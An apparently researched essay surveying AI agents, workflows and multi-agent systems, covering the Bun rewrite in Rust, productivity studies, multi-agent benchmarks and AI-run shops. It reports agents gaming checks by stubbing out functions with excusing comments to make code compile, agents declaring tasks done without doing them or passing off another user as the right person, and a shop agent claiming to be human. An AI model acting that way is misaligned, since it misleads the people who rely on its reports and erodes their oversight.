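In 2026, AI agents translated Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days with Claude, while Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, thought a small team would need a full year. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of its crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. Rewriting a large program in another language used to be a classic mistake, because it froze all other work for a year or more and gave users nothing new.

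Sumner began the rewrite of Bun by spending about three hours working out with Claude how to translate the patterns in the old code. He had Claude turn the conversation into a guide, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then ran about 50 "dynamic workflows", loops that Claude wrote and edited at his request. In a typical loop, one copy of the model did a piece of work, two others looked for faults without seeing its reasoning, and a fourth applied their corrections. At one stage 64 copies were working through about 16,000 compiler errors.

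The copies went wrong in ways nobody had planned for. Two minutes into the main translation, they were undoing one another's work with commands that affected the whole shared project, so Sumner had the workflow forbid those commands. Later, when their task was to make everything compile, they began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to excuse it. He added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem was gone within a few hours. For most of the 11 days, he read the output and fixed the loops instead of the code.

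The project ended when Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks, passed on all six kinds of computer that Bun supports. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the account comes from an interested party, but the Rust version is in public use. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had run on it since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found a version of Bun that had not yet been publicly released inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer.

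Both sides of the dispute can cite Bun as evidence. The copies that translated files and repaired errors were agents, which read what they needed and chose their own changes, but a workflow set the order of work, the reviews and the forbidden commands. The case weakens the assumption that rebuilding a process takes a company years. Sumner rebuilt his several times in two weeks, usually by describing the change to Claude. But he had the unusual advantages of an old program that specified exactly what the new one should do and a million checks to test whether it did. An insurer deciding how to treat an unfamiliar kind of claim has no old version to copy and no test that shows the decision was fair.

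### Much more code, slightly more software

Writing code is also only part of producing software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the public records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with data on their use of AI. It used a matched event study, which compares people before and after they adopt a tool with similar people who have not adopted it, and measured coding activity by commits, the batches of changes that developers save to a project. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work independently.

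Most of this gain did not reach users. MIT Sloan reports that the developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) quotes figures with an even wider gap for the latest tools, 741% more lines of code but 20% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

They attribute this to bottlenecks where people still have to decide what to build, review it and release it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. A value so far below 1 means that a great deal of AI effort does little to make up for a shortage of human effort.

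A standard formula shows what that implies. If A is AI effort, H is human effort, both start at 1 and they have equal weight, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the power of −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Raise A to 2.8, which is a gain of 180%, leave H alone, and output rises by 24%. Raise A without limit and output still rises by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, so the closeness to the measured 30% is partly luck. The formula behaves like the approval times in Gwern's argument, where a faster machine soon makes little difference unless the human part changes too.

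Releases are an imperfect measure of output, because a developer may put more improvements into each release and a company may build software that only its own staff use. The study also appeared in May 2026, before the strongest agents of that year. It is still strong evidence that a rise in coding activity does not imply an equal rise in what companies produce.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the general version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that a machine can check and its performance on open-ended work, which fits METR's latest results.

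Their argument is well supported so far, but it favours workflows less than it might seem to because, as Bryan argued, general agents also have to wait for the company around them to change. Each bottleneck is also a reason to automate the next step. Once code is quick to write, reviewing it becomes the bottleneck, and Sumner gave most of the reviewing to Claude as well. How long organisations can hold back the effects depends on whether people still do the remaining steps because machines do them badly or because nobody has handed them over yet.

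### A comparison that would settle more

Supporters of general agents have a good case in programming. One general model reads, writes, tests and repairs code, and programmers who use it rarely plan its steps beforehand. The length of tasks that agents can complete also kept doubling through 2026. Supporters of workflows can point to the short runs and frequent human checks in most other deployments, and to the loops around the agents that rewrote Bun.

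Comparing open-ended agents and fixed workflows on the same work would help decide between them. *Less Is More* made this comparison for small models answering questions about programs. An insurer could divide its incoming claims at random between a general agent that uses the office's existing systems and a workflow built around the same model. It would compare the full cost of each correctly settled claim, including the cost of building the system, checking its work and correcting its mistakes. More time-horizon results will not decide the question, because a better model improves both designs. Sales of "agents" will not decide it either, as long as the word covers both.

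The answer probably depends on how many claims of each kind arrive. Suppose both designs are equally accurate, but the agent costs 5,000 dollars to set up and 4 dollars a claim, while the workflow costs 100,000 dollars to build and 1 dollar a claim. The workflow is cheaper after about 32,000 claims, so the insurer should use it for spoiled food and leave rarer claims to the agent. If an agent can build the workflow for 8,000 dollars, as Claude built Sumner's loops, the workflow is cheaper after only 1,000 claims. Better general agents could therefore lead to more workflows, because the agents would build them.

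The insurer would learn most by repeating the comparison with each new model and including some kinds of claim that neither system had handled before. If the agent's disadvantage on common claims shrank each time, workflows would look like a temporary support for weak models. If the disadvantage held steady while the models improved, Cotton-Barratt's picture of the office would be the better one, whatever did the rebuilding.

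## Whether groups of agents do better than one

Sutskever's automated organisation and Patel's automated firm both depend on machines benefiting from division of labour. Copies of one model cannot gain from differences in knowledge as people do, but they might gain by working at the same time, by reading more between them than a single copy can take in, or by catching one another's mistakes. Researchers have looked for these gains in experiments since 2025, and the results depend heavily on the task and on what the group was compared with.

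### Common designs and what they cost

Most multi-agent systems use one of three designs or a mixture of them. In the first, a lead agent hands pieces of a job to helpers. In the second, several agents attempt the same job separately, and a vote decides the answer. Anthropic's 2024 guide already included both. The third is debate, in which each agent answers the question, reads the others' answers and revises its own over several rounds.

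Communication takes more work as a group grows. If each of n agents talks to every other, the group has n(n − 1)/2 links, so 16 agents have 120. If one of the 16 leads and the other 15 are helpers that talk only to it, there are only 15 links, but every result must pass through the lead, and a helper that discovers a problem cannot warn the others directly. Agents that only vote need no links to each other.

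Debate also makes each agent read more. Developers measure this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing groups with single agents, calculates how many separate attempts by one agent would use as many tokens as a debate. If K agents debate for T rounds and read only one another's latest answers, the number is

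KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single attempt. If r is one half, three rounds among five agents cost as much as 35 attempts by one agent, and three rounds among 16 agents cost as much as 288. Anyone who compares that debate with a single attempt is giving one side a much larger budget.

### Two engineering teams disagree

In June 2025 two companies that build agents published opposite-sounding advice a day apart.

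Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts several helpers, which search at the same time and report back. A group with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's own test of research questions. One task was to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find them.

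The group also used many more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. If the test was typical, the group used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that groups work mainly because they let the system use enough tokens, since each helper has its own context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The company did not report how a single Opus 4 would have done with the same number of tokens spread over several attempts.

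Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 helpers for simple questions. When the lead agent gave a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one helper studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each helper a clear objective, a format for its answer and the limits of its task.

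Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, made the opposing case in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). In its hypothetical example, a lead agent has to copy the mobile game Flappy Bird. It asks one helper for a background with green pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second produces a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the lead has to combine them. Copying the full task to both helpers does not solve the problem, because each still makes choices about style that the other cannot see. Yan concluded that agents should share the complete record of their work, and that every action contains unstated decisions that may conflict with another agent's. He recommended a single agent working in sequence, with another model to condense its history when the job gets too long.

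These positions differ less than they seem to. Anthropic's helpers mostly read and reported what they found, so they could not interfere with one another's work. Anthropic also warned that most programming has fewer parts that can be done in parallel. An insurer could safely have ten agents look up the weather, the policy and the customer's past claims at once. If ten agents each wrote a paragraph of the settlement letter, the letter might offer the customer several different amounts.

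### Which tasks gain and which lose

The broadest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT. The study tested a single agent against four kinds of group: a lead with helpers, debating peers, a hybrid in which a lead's helpers could also talk to one another, and isolated agents whose answers were joined together without a vote. It gave every design the same tools and instructions and limited the total number of working rounds, so agents in a group had to share the rounds that a single agent would have had to itself. The expanded version covers 260 combinations of design, task and model.

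| Tasks | One agent's score | A stronger group design | A weaker group design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Lead with helpers, +80.8% | Isolated agents, +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | Debate, +9.2% | Isolated agents, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Debate, +5.6% | Isolated agents, −11% |
| Work on a command line | 34.4% | Isolated agents, +1.7% | Lead with helpers, −19.2% |
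| Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Isolated agents, −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Isolated agents, −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Averaged over everything, groups did 0.3% worse than one agent, but this average leaves out almost all of what the study found.

The records of the agents' work help explain the extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news about a merger while another read official filings and a third considered the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Sending messages about these steps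 used up effort that the agents needed to complete them.

Kim and colleagues suggest that groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but the rule is rough even in their own results. Debate between agents helped with office tasks, where one agent already scored 63%. On command-line tasks, where one agent scored only 34%, using a lead agent with helpers lowered performance by almost a fifth. Whether the parts of a task depend on one another seems to matter more. If the rule is even roughly right, though, groups will help with fewer tasks as models improve, and will be most useful for jobs that single agents still mostly fail.

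The overhead was 58% for isolated agents, 263% for debate, 285% for a lead with helpers and 515% for the hybrid. Having a lead did not reduce overhead compared with debate, probably because the groups had at most four members and so few links between them to remove. Kim and colleagues also calculated that errors multiplied 17.2 times among isolated agents and 4.4 times under a lead, but these figures estimate the extra work that mistakes caused. Measured by tasks failed, the groups' error rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

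### How groups go wrong

"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, catalogues the failures of groups of agents rather than their scores. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the collection contains 1,642 records of groups working in seven software frameworks and distinguishes 14 kinds of failure in three families: badly specified roles or tasks, agents misunderstanding or ignoring one another, and failure to check the result properly.

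*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that made forecasts. In one group, an agent with the correct minority view gave it up because of criticism from its peers. In another, where the agents worked in a chain, the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

Cemri and colleagues expected such failures to persist as models improved. *The Six Sigma Agent* quotes their warning that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review that describes an earlier version of the study, reports that clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough by themselves to fix the problem. But a catalogue of group failures cannot show that a single agent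 would have succeeded at the same tasks.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents with a single agent. It used 32 puzzles that a single model could usually solve when given all the facts, then gave two copies of the model half the facts each and let them talk. Across 11 models, working in pairs cut the success rate of the weakest by about half, and the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable. In the failed conversations, agents invented facts, did not ask for facts they lacked, did not combine the two halves, or accepted an answer without working it out again. Adding instructions about these four habits recovered a substantial part of the loss, which was therefore due largely to how the models conversed rather than how well they reasoned.

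Each of these pairs was two copies of one model, so the result counts against Patel's expectation that copies would communicate almost perfectly, at least for the models of 2025 and early 2026. But the most capable models lost the least, and that trend supports Patel's expectation.

Communication may be harder between companies than within them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the groups Cemri and colleagues studied shared a workspace and a coordinating program. Agents that serve different owners and keep private information can fail in other ways, and an act that is loyal to one owner may be a failure for another. The market of specialised agents that Tomašev and colleagues imagine would face this problem constantly.

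### One agent with the same budget

There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win on equal terms. Let C be everything one agent can read, M the messages that a group's members write from it, and Y the correct answer. Whatever M reveals about Y came from C, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that reads everything and uses it perfectly can therefore do at least as well as one that reads only its colleagues' summaries. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give this argument and also say where it stops applying. Real models overlook things in long or confusing texts, and a group might overlook fewer.

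They tested both parts of the argument on questions that require linking several facts, and gave the single agent and the groups the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. With 1,000 thinking tokens, one agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, while debate, the best of five group designs, answered 38.8%. With 10,000, the single agent scored 42.6% and the best group 42.3%. Groups did better only with 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning. In a separate test, a chain of agents did better than the single agent once the researchers had replaced 70% of the text with random words. The study used models from 2025 without tools, so it doesn't cover the searching and programming that groups are mostly built for.

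A test that gave agents tasks to carry out had a similar result with a much weaker model. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a group made up of a planner, an executor and a critic on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. They gave both sides the same number of model calls for improving their instructions. The group succeeded at 76.9% of the tasks and the single agent at 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the group used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The critic never changed what the executor did. All three roles ran on the same small model, which may have been too weak to play them differently.

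Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies to see how much the choice of baseline mattered. In 123 comparisons, a group had beaten one agent's single attempt. When the agent could make several attempts and take a vote, the group's advantage disappeared in 53 of them. It remained in the other 70, though in some of these the single agent had used fewer resources than the group. Six of the nine studies were sceptical to begin with, so the proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

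Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of a small open model on difficult exam questions. The debate scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens a question, while a vote among 16 separate attempts scored 58.1% with about 14,000. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. But the five debating copies all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five copies that answered separately. An insurer that pays out automatically whenever its agents all agree should therefore prefer agents that have not discussed the claim.

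### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Most of these experiments used tasks that one agent could finish in one session. In February 2026 Anthropic published a much larger case, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system, at a cost of just under 20,000 dollars.

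The group had no leader, and its members sent each other no messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, and if two claimed the same one, the software that stored the project made the second choose again. Each of the 16 agents dealt only with the shared project, so the group needed 16 links instead of the 120 it would take to connect every pair.

This worked while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different one. When the agents moved on to compiling Linux, which was a single task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the Linux files and the agents' compiler for a random selection, so that different agents found different bugs. Cotton-Barratt's managers do much the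 same when they reshape work to suit machines.

Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compiler tools, reviewed the code and likened it to "a competent textbook implementation". The programs the compiler produced ran slowly, and towards the end of development new features often broke old ones.

Carlini did not have one agent attempt the same project, so nobody knows whether the group wrote a better compiler than a single agent would have. The group was almost certainly faster. If the sessions were equally long and all 16 agents were always busy, one agent would have needed about 32 weeks to work through the same sessions, at the same cost. Comparisons of accuracy at equal cost don't measure this advantage in speed. A forecaster could accept every result in favour of single agents and still expect companies to use groups, because customers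 and managers dislike waiting.

*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reported that some groups of agents now worked, ten months after Yan had advised against them. He observed that the compiler and similar demonstrations had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. In the designs that Cognition found useful, one agent does all the writing and others advise it. A second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58% of them severe. Devin can also manage copies of itself on larger jobs. Yan still called unstructured swarms of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

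The reviewer worked best when it had seen none of the writer's earlier work, which is in tension with Yan's 2025 advice to share everything. He explains that models become less careful as their context fills up, and that a reviewer that hasn't read the instructions is freer to question them. The result somewhat eases the worry that copies of one model share the same blind spots. But Cognition sells both agents, and it did not report how many of the bugs Devin would have found by itself with the same extra tokens and a fresh start.

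### Organisation or spending

On self-contained questions, most of the measured advantage of groups seems to come from using more computation. The case for groups is stronger when a job splits into independent parts. Kim and colleagues found their large gain in financial analysis even when they held the number of rounds equal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists conditions under which talking could help: the agents hold different information, something outside the group can check their work, or they run on different models that make different mistakes. Anthropic's research agents met the first condition and Carlini's programming agents met the second, but identical copies debating the same question meet none.

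Suppose an insurer's group of agents decides 90% of claims correctly at 3 dollars each, and a single agent decides 84% correctly at 1 dollar. This does not show that organisation helps, because the insurer could spend the same 3 dollars on three attempts by the single agent and take the majority decision. If the errors were independent, the majority would be right 93% of the time. In practice the attempts would share some errors, so the true figure would be lower, and the insurer would have to run the test to find out which option is more accurate.

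A fair test gives both sides the same model and tools and lets the single agent use its resources in the best way it can. Exact equality is rarely possible, since two systems can use the same number of tokens and still differ in price or speed. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore proposes choosing which resources to compare before seeing any results. The single agent must then have had at least as much of them as the group to support the conclusion that the group is better, and no more than the group to support the conclusion that it is no better. Voting across several attempts works when the insurer either pays or refuses an insurance claim, but no two attempts at a long report will match, so one further call should read them all and choose or combine them. The test should also record how long each side took, because the main benefit of Carlini's 16 agents was speed.

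### When a group counts as one agent

Whether a group works well is a separate question from whether it is an agent with a goal of its own. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test for group agents, which they call collective agents. To pass, the group must behave as we would predict by treating its joint actions as rational and directed at a goal.

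The test compares two models of the same situation. The detailed model contains every member of the group, with its own preferences and choices. The simple one replaces them all with a single agent that has a single goal. The simple model must correctly predict how the group behaves now and how its behaviour changes when somebody intervenes, for instance by altering what some members want. The single agent's behaviour must also change in at least some circumstances. This condition excludes trivial cases, because anything, even a stone, could be described as an agent that is indifferent to every outcome.

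Their example is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. Pollution benefits the country that produces it up to a point, while the world's total harms everyone. If country c is a single agent, it values its own pollution q and the world total Q at

A q − B q² − D Q²

where A, B and D describe its preferences. Its best choice is then q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q, so it pollutes less when the rest of the world pollutes more. The researchers changed how much individual citizens wanted pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate each change into a new value of A/B for the country. They then checked whether the countries polluted as the formula predicted.

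Whether treating countries as agents improved predictions depended on the voting rule. When each country adopted the median of its citizens' votes, the prediction error was 89% lower than if one assumed that nothing would change. Under a more elaborate rule, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, it was 95% lower. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the predictions were 9% worse than assuming no change.

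An insurer could try something similar with its claims agents by telling a few of them to give more weight to the risk of fraud. It could then see whether the department's payouts change as they would if a single decision-maker with one goal were setting them.

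## Whether AI can run an organisation, and who keeps authority

A group of AI agents can behave like a single decision-maker and still be bad at business. Running a business is harder to test than answering questions or repairing a program, because each decision affects later ones and the results may take months to appear. Researchers first tested AI in simulated companies, then in real shops in 2025.

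### Simulated businesses

In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested AI agents in an imaginary software start-up with its own file store, chat system and project tracker. A language model played the agents' colleagues. Each agent faced 175 tasks in areas such as programming, project management, finance and administration, and earned points at checkpoints within each task. Half of its score on a task was the share of points it earned, and the other half was a bonus for completing the whole task.

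The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% overall, at about $4 a task. Those figures imply it earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed, so most failures were not near misses. Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial work that people find easier. One agent asked a colleague whom to meet next, got a name, and considered the task finished without contacting that person. Another could not find the right person in the chat system, so it gave a different user that person's name.

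Other models have long since overtaken the ones that produced these scores. The test also covered the work of employees more than that of managers, because a person had already decided that each task was worth doing.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs, came closer to management by having one agent run a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run. In its shortest run, it could not work out how to stock the machine, sent an email saying the business had closed, and objected when the fees continued.

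*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test with a larger business. Each of five models ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. The agents chose from 1,372 products, set prices, ordered stock and paid 35 yuan each time staff visited a machine. The pattern of demand came from a real vending company's records. For comparison, an ordinary program ran the same business by fixed rules, much as a workflow would.

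The program sets its stock levels with a rule that economists have used since the 1950s. If a missed sale costs *u* and an unsold item costs *o*, the business should stock enough to meet demand with probability *u*/(*u* + *o*). When a missed sale costs 3 yuan and an unsold item costs 1 yuan, that probability is 75%, so even a well-run machine wastes some stock and sometimes runs out.

| Manager | Assets after 180 days, from 40,000 yuan | Stock wasted | Shelf space filled |
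|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 0.60% | 89% |
| Ordinary program | 211,000 | 0.17% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 0.60% | 42% |

Every agent increased its assets in all three of its runs, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, partly because its machines were completely empty about a quarter of the time. One Kimi K3 agent ordered 80 more units of a product when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. A GLM agent corrected an impossible delivery plan on day 163 and submitted the same plan on day 168. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, although changes in weather and stock may partly explain this.

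The best agent finished with 47% more than a competent program, so the result is more favourable to agents than the four losses suggest. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra, whose time horizon METR estimated at about a working week, but it shows that an ordinary program is still hard for an AI manager to beat when the work consists of repeated decisions about stock.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

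In 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was little more than a fridge and some baskets. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers through the company's chat system. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge and acted as Claudius's wholesaler without telling it.

The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also once claimed to be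 a person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic still thought AI middle managers could plausibly arrive soon. Better tools and models could fix many of the failures, and an AI manager would only have to match human performance at a lower cost.

The second phase described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) partly supports this. With newer models, customer records, a web browser and a constant view of what each item had cost, Claudius mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made it research price and delivery time before quoting either, so some of the improvement came from adding workflow to the agent.

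Giving Claudius a boss worked less well. Anthropic added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and approved financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic blamed their shared blind spots on their running on the same model. Patel's company of copies would have the same problem. A third agent, which designed clothing and other branded goods, was more successful, probably because its job was clearly separate.

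People still had to intervene. Claudius and Seymour were ready to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958, until an employee told them it was illegal. Claudius offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. After another employee made unsupported claims about a vote to name the chief executive, Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected to the post, and the project's overseers had to reinstate Seymour. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so a person had to approve every purchase.

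Anthropic's employees eventually tired of trying to trick the agent, which may have helped its profits. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* later tried their own machine and talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Who ran Andon Market

Andon Labs already had a small vending business. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines and more than 14,000 dollars in sales but does not give profits. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and gave a Claude-based agent named Luna 100,000 dollars to run it. Petersson said the company's businesses had zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026), which also reported that each had a lead agent with helpers for jobs such as buying stock.

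The details show a more mixed arrangement. The division of work below comes mainly from SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) and News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

| Matter | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
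| Setting up | Chose the logo, the interior design and the goods | Set the goal, signed a three-year lease at 7,500 dollars a month and helped with permits |
| Staff | Advertised jobs, held about 20 interviews, chose employees and planned shifts | Employed the staff legally and guaranteed their pay |
| Daily trade | Ordered stock, set prices and processed sales by telephone | Greeted customers, filled shelves and watched for thieves |
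| Dismissing an employee | Recommended it | Prompted Luna to consider it, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |
| Supervision | Asked for help when a tool failed or a strategic question was unclear | Received automatic alerts when Luna broke its rules, and could step in |

Headlines presented the dismissal as an AI firing a person. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, so the lateness continued for months. Andon Labs then prompted Luna to search its memory for policies and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna's recommendation mattered, but people had asked for it and could have rejected it.

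Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the name of the AI agent Luna, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. The shop's staff describe the work differently. One clerk told a reporter that it was almost as though he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. Another said "I have to boss the boss", according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. It also posted an employee's salary where colleagues could see it.

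In September, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that the shop had taken about 20,000 dollars in five months and had a little over 60,000 dollars of its budget left. The AI alone had cost about 20,000 dollars. The remaining budget implies that the shop must have spent about 60,000 dollars from its account. Five months' rent (37,500 dollars) and the AI would use up 57,500 of that, leaving only 2,500 dollars for stock, furnishings and the wages of two or three people. Andon Labs must be paying for some of this separately, so the full loss is larger than the published one.

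AI costs were much lower in the vending simulation. Figures from Shi and colleagues imply that GPT-6.1 Sol's model calls cost about 240 dollars a run, less than 1% of what it added to the business. Luna has to answer telephones, manage staff and check camera images as well as order stock, and the AI costs are spread over few customers.

### A café without fresh food

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. Mona did well at tasks with a clear end point. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating.

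Mona ordered supplies badly, buying 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. An Andon Labs employee blamed some of the unnecessary orders on Mona's limited context window, which no longer held the earlier ones. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup.

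A newer model did not make the café profitable. In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November. On many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026) reports that Mona had stopped ordering any fresh food after some went unsold in the summer. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball, and people who came in for lunch walked out. Under the stocking rule in the vending test, eliminating all waste makes sense only if a missed sale costs nothing.

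We can't tell from either business how much worse AI is than a person at running a shop, because nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager. New shops often lose money, and Andon Labs' founders told reporters they did not expect theirs to be lucrative. The company also has an interest in the publicity. In September it announced Pion, an agent it says can run any company autonomously, although customers had to join a waiting list. A month earlier, Petersson had told *The New York Times* that the experiment showed why businesses should not give AI full control.

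The shops are still useful evidence of how software and people might divide the work. Software is at the centre and people are at the edges, as Buterin imagined for a DAO, but the people also notice the software's mistakes. In Cotton-Barratt's story, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032. Andon Labs has instead kept the workers and tried to replace the manager first.

### Inside the AI laboratories

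The companies that make the models are the most advanced case. They get the newest systems first, employ people who know how to use them, and do a lot of work that a computer can check.

OpenAI's 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours is impressive, but too low for agents to run an organisation unaided. If a project had five such tasks with independent outcomes, agents would complete all five without help only about 2% of the time, so someone would usually have to notice a failure and repair it. The success rate also varied widely by kind of work, and a department that mostly monitored training runs could leave far more to its agents. OpenAI counted only tasks that its staff had handed over, so people were still deciding what was worth doing. These results are well short of OpenAI's fifth level, at which AI does the work of an organisation.

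Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person who writes half of a change counts the same as one who only tells the agent what to build, so the figure doesn't show how much people decided.

The laboratories have automated the work beneath human managers, whereas Andon Labs automated management and kept human workers. The laboratories' arrangement has gone much better so far. The comparison is loose, because programming suits AI better than shopkeeping does and the laboratories have far more money, but it gives companies a practical reason to keep people in charge of direction for now. Drexler tried to answer whether that reason would still hold if AI managers were better.

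### Drexler's argument for keeping strategy human

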